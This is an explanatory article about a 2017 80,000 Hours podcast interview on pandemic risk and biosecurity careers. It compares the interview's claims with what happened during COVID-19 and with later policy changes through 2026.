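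The new rules seem to cover every pathogen, not just those on a list, which fixes a weakness Lempel had pointed out. But they require judging before an experiment whether it could cause serious harm, whereas a scientist can check a list. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told a publication that Huxiu's reporters used as a source that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, whom Lempel had interviewed in 2014, thought the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. An outright ban also removes the step Lempel wanted, in which scientists could argue that the benefits justified the risk.

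Besides safety rules, Lempel wanted research on how to build a culture in which amateur biologists notice when somebody is working unsafely, and on organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory. He also hoped someone would identify the safety rules that achieve nothing. Scientists find the rules tiresome, and he thought they would follow the useful ones more willingly if the useless ones were dropped.

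### Detection and response

Doctors test for one disease at a time, so Lempel wanted a test that could identify many, including new ones, preferably on the spot. He also wanted ways to detect diseases that, like HIV, spread long before they cause symptoms. He hoped hospital records might reveal an unusual rise in patients, but two earlier attempts to automate detection had disappointed. Google Flu Trends, which tracked flu through people's searches, had stopped working, and few people were optimistic about the US government's sensors for airborne pathogens.

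Lempel favoured responding to outbreaks with vaccine platforms, which are methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen once they know its genetic sequence. He thought countries should share the cost of this research, because each has too little reason to pay for protection against a rare event that could start anywhere. He also wanted an international body, either WHO or a new one, to have money and staff ready before an outbreak.

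Lempel said he was "pretty agnostic" about which of the three stages mattered most, but he gave lower priority to reducing contact between people and wild animals. That work addresses almost only natural outbreaks, and it requires changing the habits of huge numbers of people, with different methods for different animals. His ranking depends on his concern for the long run. He thought the next big outbreak would probably be natural and come from an animal, so someone mainly worried about the next decade could reasonably reverse the ranking. He told listeners that people he respected disagreed with him.

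Wiblin suggested keeping spare vaccine factories ready. Lempel liked the idea but doubted that politicians would leave them idle. Eventually there would be a minor outbreak of a common disease, and people would demand to know why the factories were not in use. He preferred research into faster manufacturing. The same objection applies to the standing emergency response teams he wanted, which also look wasteful in quiet years. But the teams could practise on small outbreaks, which might make them easier to justify.

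### Snyder-Beattie's plan to buy time

The treatments and vaccines Lempel favoured would still take months to arrive. In 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the Open Philanthropy programme that Lempel had helped to start, described to 80,000 Hours how people might survive until then. His plan has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection and medical countermeasures. In the plan, medical countermeasures eventually end the catastrophe, and the other three parts keep society running until they are ready.

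The central item is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable silicone mask with replaceable filters. It stops about 99% of particles, and the model he recommended also filters the wearer's exhaled breath. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear it, exposure falls by a factor of $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$, which he believed would stop even measles. The filters last six months and the mask keeps for about 20 years. Wiblin had paid about $50 each, but Snyder-Beattie was fairly confident the price could fall to $10, or 50 cents per person per year over the mask's life. At that price, masks for all 340 million Americans would cost about $170 million a year.

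Other estimates are higher. Wiblin estimated that $10 masks for a billion essential workers worldwide would cost $10 billion. 80,000 Hours now cites modelling by Blueprint Biosecurity that puts the cost of maintaining such a stockpile for 20 years at around $50 billion. That averages $2.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States alone spends on biodefence.

A mask works even if nobody knows which pathogen is in the air, so an attacker cannot defeat it by making a virus resistant to vaccines. But people have to wear it properly, possibly for months. It is hard to talk through, it gets wet inside, and a beard breaks the seal. Snyder-Beattie expected that people would put up with this if the disease was deadly enough.

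His ideas for buildings are less certain. Glycol vapour, which is used in theatre fog, can cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000 in a closed room, but he thought ventilation would reduce this to about 30 in practice. The improvised air filters he proposed for homes existed only on paper, and he knew of nobody working on them full time. Wiblin said Snyder-Beattie's team believed the whole plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes, but so much of it is untested that this is best read as a hope.

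For detection, the programme was paying for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one disease. The Nucleic Acid Observatory was doing this with sewage from more than 20 areas of the United States. It expected to detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it, which Snyder-Beattie called "not very good". In a city of a million people, that could mean nearly 10,000 infections, far too many for the contact tracing Lempel described. But detection at that stage would be a big improvement for a disease that spreads unnoticed for years.

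Lempel mentioned masks only in passing, as something hospitals in poor countries run out of. Still, he and Snyder-Beattie differ partly in emphasis, since most of Snyder-Beattie's budget was going to prevention, including better DNA screening.

### Careers, then and now

Lempel thought almost any scientific or political background could be useful, and he named people and places for most of the routes he suggested.

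| Route | Work he had in mind | Where he suggested looking |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | Forecasting outbreaks, testing ways to contain them, estimating the danger of a laboratory leak | The CDC's field training programme; Marc Lipsitch at Harvard; Jeffrey Shaman at Columbia |
| Synthetic biology | Building safety into organisms, speeding up countermeasures | George Church at Harvard; Drew Endy and Megan Palmer at Stanford; Kevin Esvelt at MIT |
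| Medicine | Developing vaccines and tests, treating rare infections | Joint medical and research degrees; the University of Nebraska; Emory University |
| Policy | Advising lawmakers, comparing regulations | Congressional committees; the Center for Health Security; Chatham House |
| Security | Preventing attacks, funding risky research | The Defense Threat Reduction Agency; the research agencies DARPA and IARPA |
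| Start-ups | Finding faster ways to make countermeasures for new pathogens | No company came to mind |

Lempel wanted specialists to learn about neighbouring fields. When he asked people who had spent their careers on surveillance how vaccine development should change, they did not know enough to answer. Universities and government agencies keep specialists in different fields apart, and those specialists often go to different conferences. People comfortable with both health and security were especially rare. He recommended the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity programme, which brings together early-career people from different fields.

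Lempel's list leans towards organisations funded by his former employer, Open Philanthropy, which had given money to the Center for Health Security, its Emerging Leaders programme and a research centre at Georgetown. The foundation may simply have found the best places, but it was a narrow source of advice.

80,000 Hours still links to the episode from its career review, *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*. Gertler and Lewis first published the review in 2021, and an audio version came out in May 2026. It keeps Lempel's broad range of routes and still recommends the Emerging Leaders programme, but it calls most strongly for "builders", meaning founders, engineers, salespeople and managers who can turn a promising idea into something millions of people can use.

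This reflects a different view of what is missing. Lempel found the field exciting because it had so many open questions, and he encouraged entrepreneurs to try risky research. Gertler and Lewis think much of the opportunity now lies in scaling up ideas they are confident can work. For a respirator stockpile, someone has to choose a design, arrange the manufacturing and deliver the masks, none of which requires a doctorate in epidemiology. Gertler and Lewis draw their confidence partly from Snyder-Beattie, whose foundation is the field's largest funder and was recruiting for these jobs when he gave his interview.

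The review also puts less weight on qualifications. Lempel talked at length about doctoral programmes and possible supervisors, while Gertler and Lewis point to Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, whose research went into proposals that helped shape the Biden administration's priorities before either had a PhD. They suggest that experienced professionals look for ways to use their existing skills, and say that retraining from scratch is rarely necessary.

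## Reception, and how the interview held up after COVID-19

Little evidence shows how people received the episode. The available listening figures cover the whole podcast, which had about 87,600 downloads or plays in 2017. Wiblin called such totals massive overestimates because they include bots and people who stop after a few seconds.

Much of the early attention came from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. *Ten new 80,000 Hours articles made for the effective altruist community* (80000_Hours, 2017), posted from the organisation's own forum account two weeks after the release, listed the episode. In September the EA Newsletter pointed readers to a podcast about pandemics, in words very close to the episode's introduction. Epidemiologists took some notice too. In 2018 CCDD, a Harvard centre that studies infectious disease, reported that a later guest had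 praised the research group of its director, Marc Lipsitch, and added that Lempel had already done so, but it did not discuss Lempel's arguments.

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) credits the interviews with Lempel and Beth Cameron, another biosecurity specialist, with improving the organisation's understanding of careers in the field. It also describes people who moved into biosecurity after the organisation told them how to contribute, partly through its podcasts. But staff had also introduced these people to others in the field, and the review does not single out Lempel's episode, so there is no way to tell how much difference the episode made. 80,000 Hours still listed the episode in 2025 as one of two highlights on its page about biosecurity strategy and policy.

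### Lempel's COVID-19 broadcasts

Lempel joined the staff of 80,000 Hours in 2018. On 3 February 2020, when the new coronavirus was still mostly in China, he and Wiblin released a 75-minute discussion of how contagious it was and how many people it might kill. 80,000 Hours' *Bonus episode* page links back to the 2017 interview. Wiblin recognised covering the news could give the organisation a reputation for amateurish commentary, but he thought the two of them knew enough to comment sensibly.

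Wiblin and Lempel recorded again on 19 March 2020, both in isolation and Lempel with a cold. By then there were about 225,000 confirmed cases and 9,300 deaths. *Emergency episode* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) begins with the speakers' qualifications, and Lempel repeated that he was not an expert. Wiblin had become more confident in their judgement because they had thought early on that the virus might spread everywhere and could plausibly kill about 1% of humanity.

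China's success in containing the disease had surprised Lempel most. He had not expected such a big country to stop a respiratory infection that had already spread so far. In 2017 he had said that contact tracing fails once an outbreak grows, which was true, but China had also closed cities and kept people at home. Wiblin wondered whether China could keep the disease under control while returning to normal life. China kept deaths very low for almost three years, then dropped its restrictions in December 2022. American researchers later estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among adults over 30 in the two months after the restrictions ended.

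Lempel's account of how people caught the virus has held up badly. He listed coughed droplets, contaminated surfaces and direct contact as the best-supported routes. He thought small airborne particles might help spread the virus, but that it was very unlikely to hang in the air for hours and infect people more than six feet away. By the end of 2021, WHO and the CDC accepted that people could catch it at longer range, especially in badly ventilated rooms. The CDC put the risk of infection from touching a contaminated surface at generally less than 1 in 10,000.

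The March episode also needed two corrections. Lempel had said that about 20% of cases were severe, which he took to mean needing intensive care and usually a ventilator. Some of the main studies used a broader definition, which the editors, in their note, took to include anyone who needed at least hospital oxygen. The second correction concerned a laboratory study that used a machine to keep the virus suspended in the air, so the study could not show that the virus would stay there by itself.

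### Greg Lewis objects

In April Lempel interviewed Greg Lewis, the biosecurity researcher whose estimates appear earlier, about how effective altruists had responded to the pandemic. Lewis thought they deserved credit overall, because they had seen the danger before most other people and most had behaved responsibly. But he said that a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" surrounded much of their discussion, and that other people with relevant expertise were so annoyed that they had considered leaving the movement.

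Some of the people Lewis criticised had compared epidemics in different countries and credited whichever policy the luckier countries had adopted, although those countries had also done many other things. Others had attacked the British government without reading the scientific advice it was getting, which he thought was weeks ahead of their own discussion. He gave such critics little credit even when they turned out to be right, because people who reason badly are sometimes right by chance.

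Lempel disputed one of Lewis's examples. Lewis had complained about people working out for themselves why early death rates can mislead, when they could have found the explanation in any epidemiology textbook. Lempel asked what was wrong with that if they ended up with the right answer. Lewis conceded that the only fault in this case was inefficiency. Lempel admitted that he had tried to buy a mask in January without thinking it through, and said he felt bad about it.

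Lempel then asked Lewis about his own broadcasts. Lewis suggested that 80,000 Hours should mostly relay what specialists thought, perhaps by giving someone like Lipsitch two hours instead of the 15 minutes a news programme might offer. Lempel worried about wasting specialists' time. He said that he and Wiblin were "unusually low cost", so he mainly wanted to know whether the episodes had done harm. Lewis didn't think they had done much, but he worried that people drawn to biosecurity by COVID-19 would copy the style in a field that needs caution and discretion. He would have preferred fewer, higher-quality pieces.

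The corrections support Lewis's point about quality, since a specialist would probably have known how the studies defined a severe case. But relaying specialists' views would not have prevented the mistake about airborne spread, because many specialists made it too. Even the WHO announced in late March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne.

Lewis thought cloth masks might do harm, partly because people would not clean them. He cited a trial in which health workers with cloth masks did worse than a comparison group, many of whom wore medical masks. Jason Abaluck and colleagues later ran a much larger trial in Bangladeshi villages. Promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11%, while the result for cloth masks was too imprecise to show a benefit. Lewis was right that the case for cloth masks was weak, but the trial gave no sign that they did harm.

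### The likeliest killer of ten million people

Wiblin introduced the 2017 episode by saying that the natural disaster most likely to kill more than 10 million people in the next 20 years was probably a pandemic. Lempel made a similar claim, which he credited to Bill Gates. COVID-19 appeared less than two and a half years later.

Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, but many countries tested few people or kept poor records. Excess deaths, the number above what would be expected from earlier years, give a better idea of the toll. WHO estimated 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. *The Economist*'s model, which also covers later years, puts the total at around 27 million. These totals include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full.

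The pandemic killed more than 10 million people by either estimate, and no war or other disaster since 2017 has killed nearly as many. This is what one would expect if Gates and Lempel were right that a pandemic was the most likely cause of so many deaths, though one event can't prove it.

COVID-19 was still far smaller than the catastrophes Lempel cared about most, which would kill "hundreds of millions". Even 27 million deaths is less than a seventh of 200 million, the lowest number that phrase could mean. It is about 0.35% of the world's population, less than an eighth of the share he said the 1918 flu killed. Lewis told him in April 2020 that the disease did not threaten civilisation. The pandemic therefore provides a good deal of evidence about Lempel's account of outbreaks, but very little about whether engineered pathogens could cause much greater harm.

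Lempel expected the next big outbreak to be natural, and no one can say for certain whether COVID-19 was. WHO's scientific advisers concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but China had not given them the information they needed to rule out a laboratory accident. The CIA leans towards a research-related origin, with low confidence.

### Spread without symptoms, and the slow alarm

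Lempel had warned about a disease that people could pass on for a long time before feeling ill. COVID-19 had this trait to a lesser degree. People usually developed symptoms about five days after infection and could infect others a day or two before that, and some never noticed they were ill. In 2021, Michael Johansson and colleagues at the CDC estimated from a model that people without symptoms caused 59% of transmission, which helps explain why asking only sick people to stay at home was not enough.

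Lempel's account of detection was partly wrong. He expected a new disease to be mistaken for malaria or flu until an unusual number of patients arrived. In Wuhan, doctors noticed a strange pneumonia in December 2019, and that month a Chinese company found a new coronavirus by sequencing the genetic material in a patient's sample, the kind of broad test Lempel had wanted.

Reporting failed, largely for the reasons Lempel gave. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, not from a formal report by China. Police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome days before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. WHO declared an international emergency ten days later.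 An independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen, a delay that was not China's fault.

Lempel had also said that countries keep quiet about outbreaks because they fear closed borders. That fear proved reasonable in November 2021, when South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant and Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

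### Vaccines, and people's willingness to take them

In 2017 Lempel guessed that a vaccine would take a few months to develop and a few more to manufacture. That was slightly optimistic, but much closer than most people would have come. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after the virus's genome appeared. In April, Lewis told Lempel that 12 to 18 months would be almost unprecedentedly fast for a vaccine, but Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome appeared.

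Vaccines reached poor countries much more slowly. At the start of 2022, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments haggled over vaccines in the middle of the crisis, as Lempel had expected.

He had also feared that people would refuse a vaccine after a few others came to harm. In March 2021 several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine because of rare blood clots, and the number of people who thought it safe fell sharply in polls in France, Germany and Spain. In the United States, the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, according to the Pew Research Center.

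It is harder to establish whether trust saved lives. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. Lewis had warned about this sort of comparison between countries, and high-trust countries differ in many other ways. Still, the finding fits what Lempel said about fragile trust. Lempel also wondered whether a pandemic might break down government and trade, but COVID-19 was too small to test that.

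### Who was in charge in America

Lempel's complaint that no single person was accountable for an American response held up well. The health secretary led the White House task force at first, the vice president replaced him after a month, and in March the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over coordinating operations. The CDC had also sent out faulty test kits, and most state laboratories could not test for weeks. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes, citing more than a decade of problems.

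The US government did better than Lempel had feared on two points. Congress approved $8.3 billion in early March 2020, within two weeks of the White House's request, whereas the money for Zika, a much less deadly disease, had taken most of a year. Lempel had also worried about poor communication between health and defence officials, and Operation Warp Speed, the programme that paid for vaccines and organised their delivery, put both groups under one command.

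Lempel was too confident about protective equipment in rich countries' hospitals. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a full pandemic, and nurses were soon reusing masks meant for a single patient. Neglect was part of the problem, but hospitals all over the world also wanted the same equipment at once, and much of it came from China.

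Many specialists had made the same mistake. In 2019 NTI and the Center for Health Security, two organisations Lempel had spoken well of, helped publish an index that ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues found that such rankings did not predict how countries fared against COVID-19.

### The measures he left out

For most of 2020 there was no vaccine, and governments relied on closing schools and businesses, limiting gatherings and asking people to wear masks. Lempel hardly discussed such measures in the 2017 interview. He talked about tracing and isolating contacts, but not about what a whole society might do while it waited for a vaccine. He didn't mention masks for the public or ventilation.

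The interview's most serious omission is measures such as border controls and lockdowns, which mattered most during the months of delay before a vaccine that Lempel himself had predicted. New Zealand used border controls and an early lockdown to keep the virus out until most adults had been vaccinated, and its excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 were close to zero. Other countries could not simply have copied it, because it was an island with few cases when it acted. But its response showed that an outbreak of a contagious respiratory disease could be stopped without a vaccine, which Lempel had thought much less likely.

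### What has changed since

Lempel said in the interview that proposals to strengthen WHO's outbreak team had led to nothing. This was already out of date in 2017, because WHO had set up a contingency fund in 2015 and a new emergencies programme in 2016, after Ebola. He also did not mention the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which several governments and foundations had launched in January 2017 to share the cost of vaccine research, an approach he had recommended. CEPI later funded early work on several COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's.

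Countries agreed to amend the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above its existing international health emergency, and each country must name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. Neither change does much to reduce a government's incentive to hide an outbreak, and a government that hides one faces no fixed penalty.

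In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a separate pandemic agreement that deals with the bargaining over samples and vaccines Lempel had described. Under the planned system, participating drug companies would get access to pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, they would set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO to distribute, at least half of that as a donation. Countries left the details to an annex due in May 2026 and decided that the agreement would not open for signature until they had adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

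The United States is outside these arrangements. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. By then his administration had also rejected the amended regulations, saying they threatened American sovereignty. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and its departure contributed to WHO cutting its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

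American support for vaccine platforms has moved away from the type that produced vaccines fastest in 2020. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a pathogen. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. The COVID-19 vaccines did become much less effective at preventing infection as the coronavirus changed, but they continued to reduce severe illness. The department has put $500 million into a platform based on whole, inactivated viruses, an older method that involves growing the virus first. It hopes the resulting vaccines will protect against many strains, which would make speed less important, but it has not yet shown that they do.

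The US government had also cancelled awards worth $766 million to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against H5 bird flu, the group that includes the virus in Lempel's worst-case scenario. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million, about 7% of the cancelled amount, towards a final-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine.
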